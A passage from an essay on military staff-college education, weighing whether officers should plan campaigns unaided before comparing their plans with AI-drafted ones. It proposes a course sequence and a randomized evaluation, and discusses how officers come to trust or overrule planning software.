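Suppose a course has 30 days for planning exercises, and a team needs five days to plan a campaign without AI or two days with it. The team can plan six campaigns without AI, 15 with it, or five if it plans each one without AI and then spends a sixth day comparing its plan with the machine's. Lacey could fairly say that 15 campaigns teach more than five, and he would be right if the students made the important decisions in all 15, but probably wrong if they mostly tidied the machine's drafts. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) warns that AI can produce plausible plans that hide the points where somebody has to choose.

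A college could also mix the two, spending 18 days on three campaigns with a comparison and the remaining 12 on six more with AI throughout. On these invented numbers, the conflict remains but is manageable.

### Plan first, then look at the machine's plan

For the campaigns with a comparison, the order of work could be:

1. Each team writes an outline plan without AI, lists its assumptions and predicts the enemy's response. The instructor keeps a copy, so nobody can revise it later.
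2. The team then sees a plan that the software drafted from the same documents.
3. The students write down every important difference and decide which version to keep.
4. Instructors play out both plans and the final one against a live opponent, and the students record which of their decisions to overrule the machine turned out well.

Some civilian evidence supports having students decide before they see an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the program made them think before relying on it, for instance by having them decide first. People also liked these designs least, so students may complain about the method even if it works.

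A college could test whether this mixed course works by randomly assigning seminars either to it or to a course with the same number of hours in which students plan with AI from the start. Every student would take two tests at the end of the course and again a year later. In one, they would plan a campaign alone. In the other, they would review several machine-drafted plans, some with a serious mistake. The graders would not know which course a student had taken.

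| Students who planned unaided first, compared with the others | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Plan better alone, catch more bad plans and accept as many good ones | The sequence works |
| Plan better alone, but reject more plans of both kinds | It keeps the skill but teaches blanket distrust |
| Do no better on either test | The extra days are wasted, at least for officers with this much experience |

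Grades for ordinary coursework could easily mislead a staff college. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot outscored the control group until they had to work alone. If the college marked only plans written with AI, it might likewise favour the course that taught less.

### What teaching does to officers' resistance

Suppose a student overrules the machine 20 times in a year. If the student's choice turns out better 14 times, the student has a fair reason to keep overruling it. If the student's choice turns out better only six times, the student should probably overrule it less often.

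In *The Character, Competence, & Control of Large Language Models* (2026), Air Force officer Michael Perry recommends treating a language model like a junior lieutenant who earns trust through measured performance under pressure. Officers taught this approach would resist bad software more reliably than officers defending their status. But they would also stop resisting once the software proved better, so teaching it could weaken the brake that professional identity now provides.

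Having students test the army's own software against live opponents could protect an army from copying a rival too soon. An officer who has watched that software lose has better evidence about it than news of a foreign victory can provide. The tests would have to be repeated constantly because models change so often. An article in *Military Strategy Magazine* reports that Army War College experiments found language models unreliable at calculation and geography. A lesson based on those findings may soon be out of date, so students are better off learning how to run such tests. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, also want the colleges to use war games to stress-test planning software.

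Teaching officers to plan without AI lets an army return to doing so if the software it adopts turns out to be bad, but it could also make officers too proud of their own planning. Jerae Perez, an Army sergeant writing for the Modern War Institute, wants military education to strengthen soldiers' occupational identity, which he thinks would help them trust machines neither too much nor too little. He offers no data, and an identity based on being a good planner might lead an officer to trust the machine too little.

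A college that ran these comparisons honestly might be among the first to learn that software plans better than its graduates. Its teachers would then have to publish evidence against much of what they teach, and Lacey already thinks AI threatens the jobs of all but a few of them.
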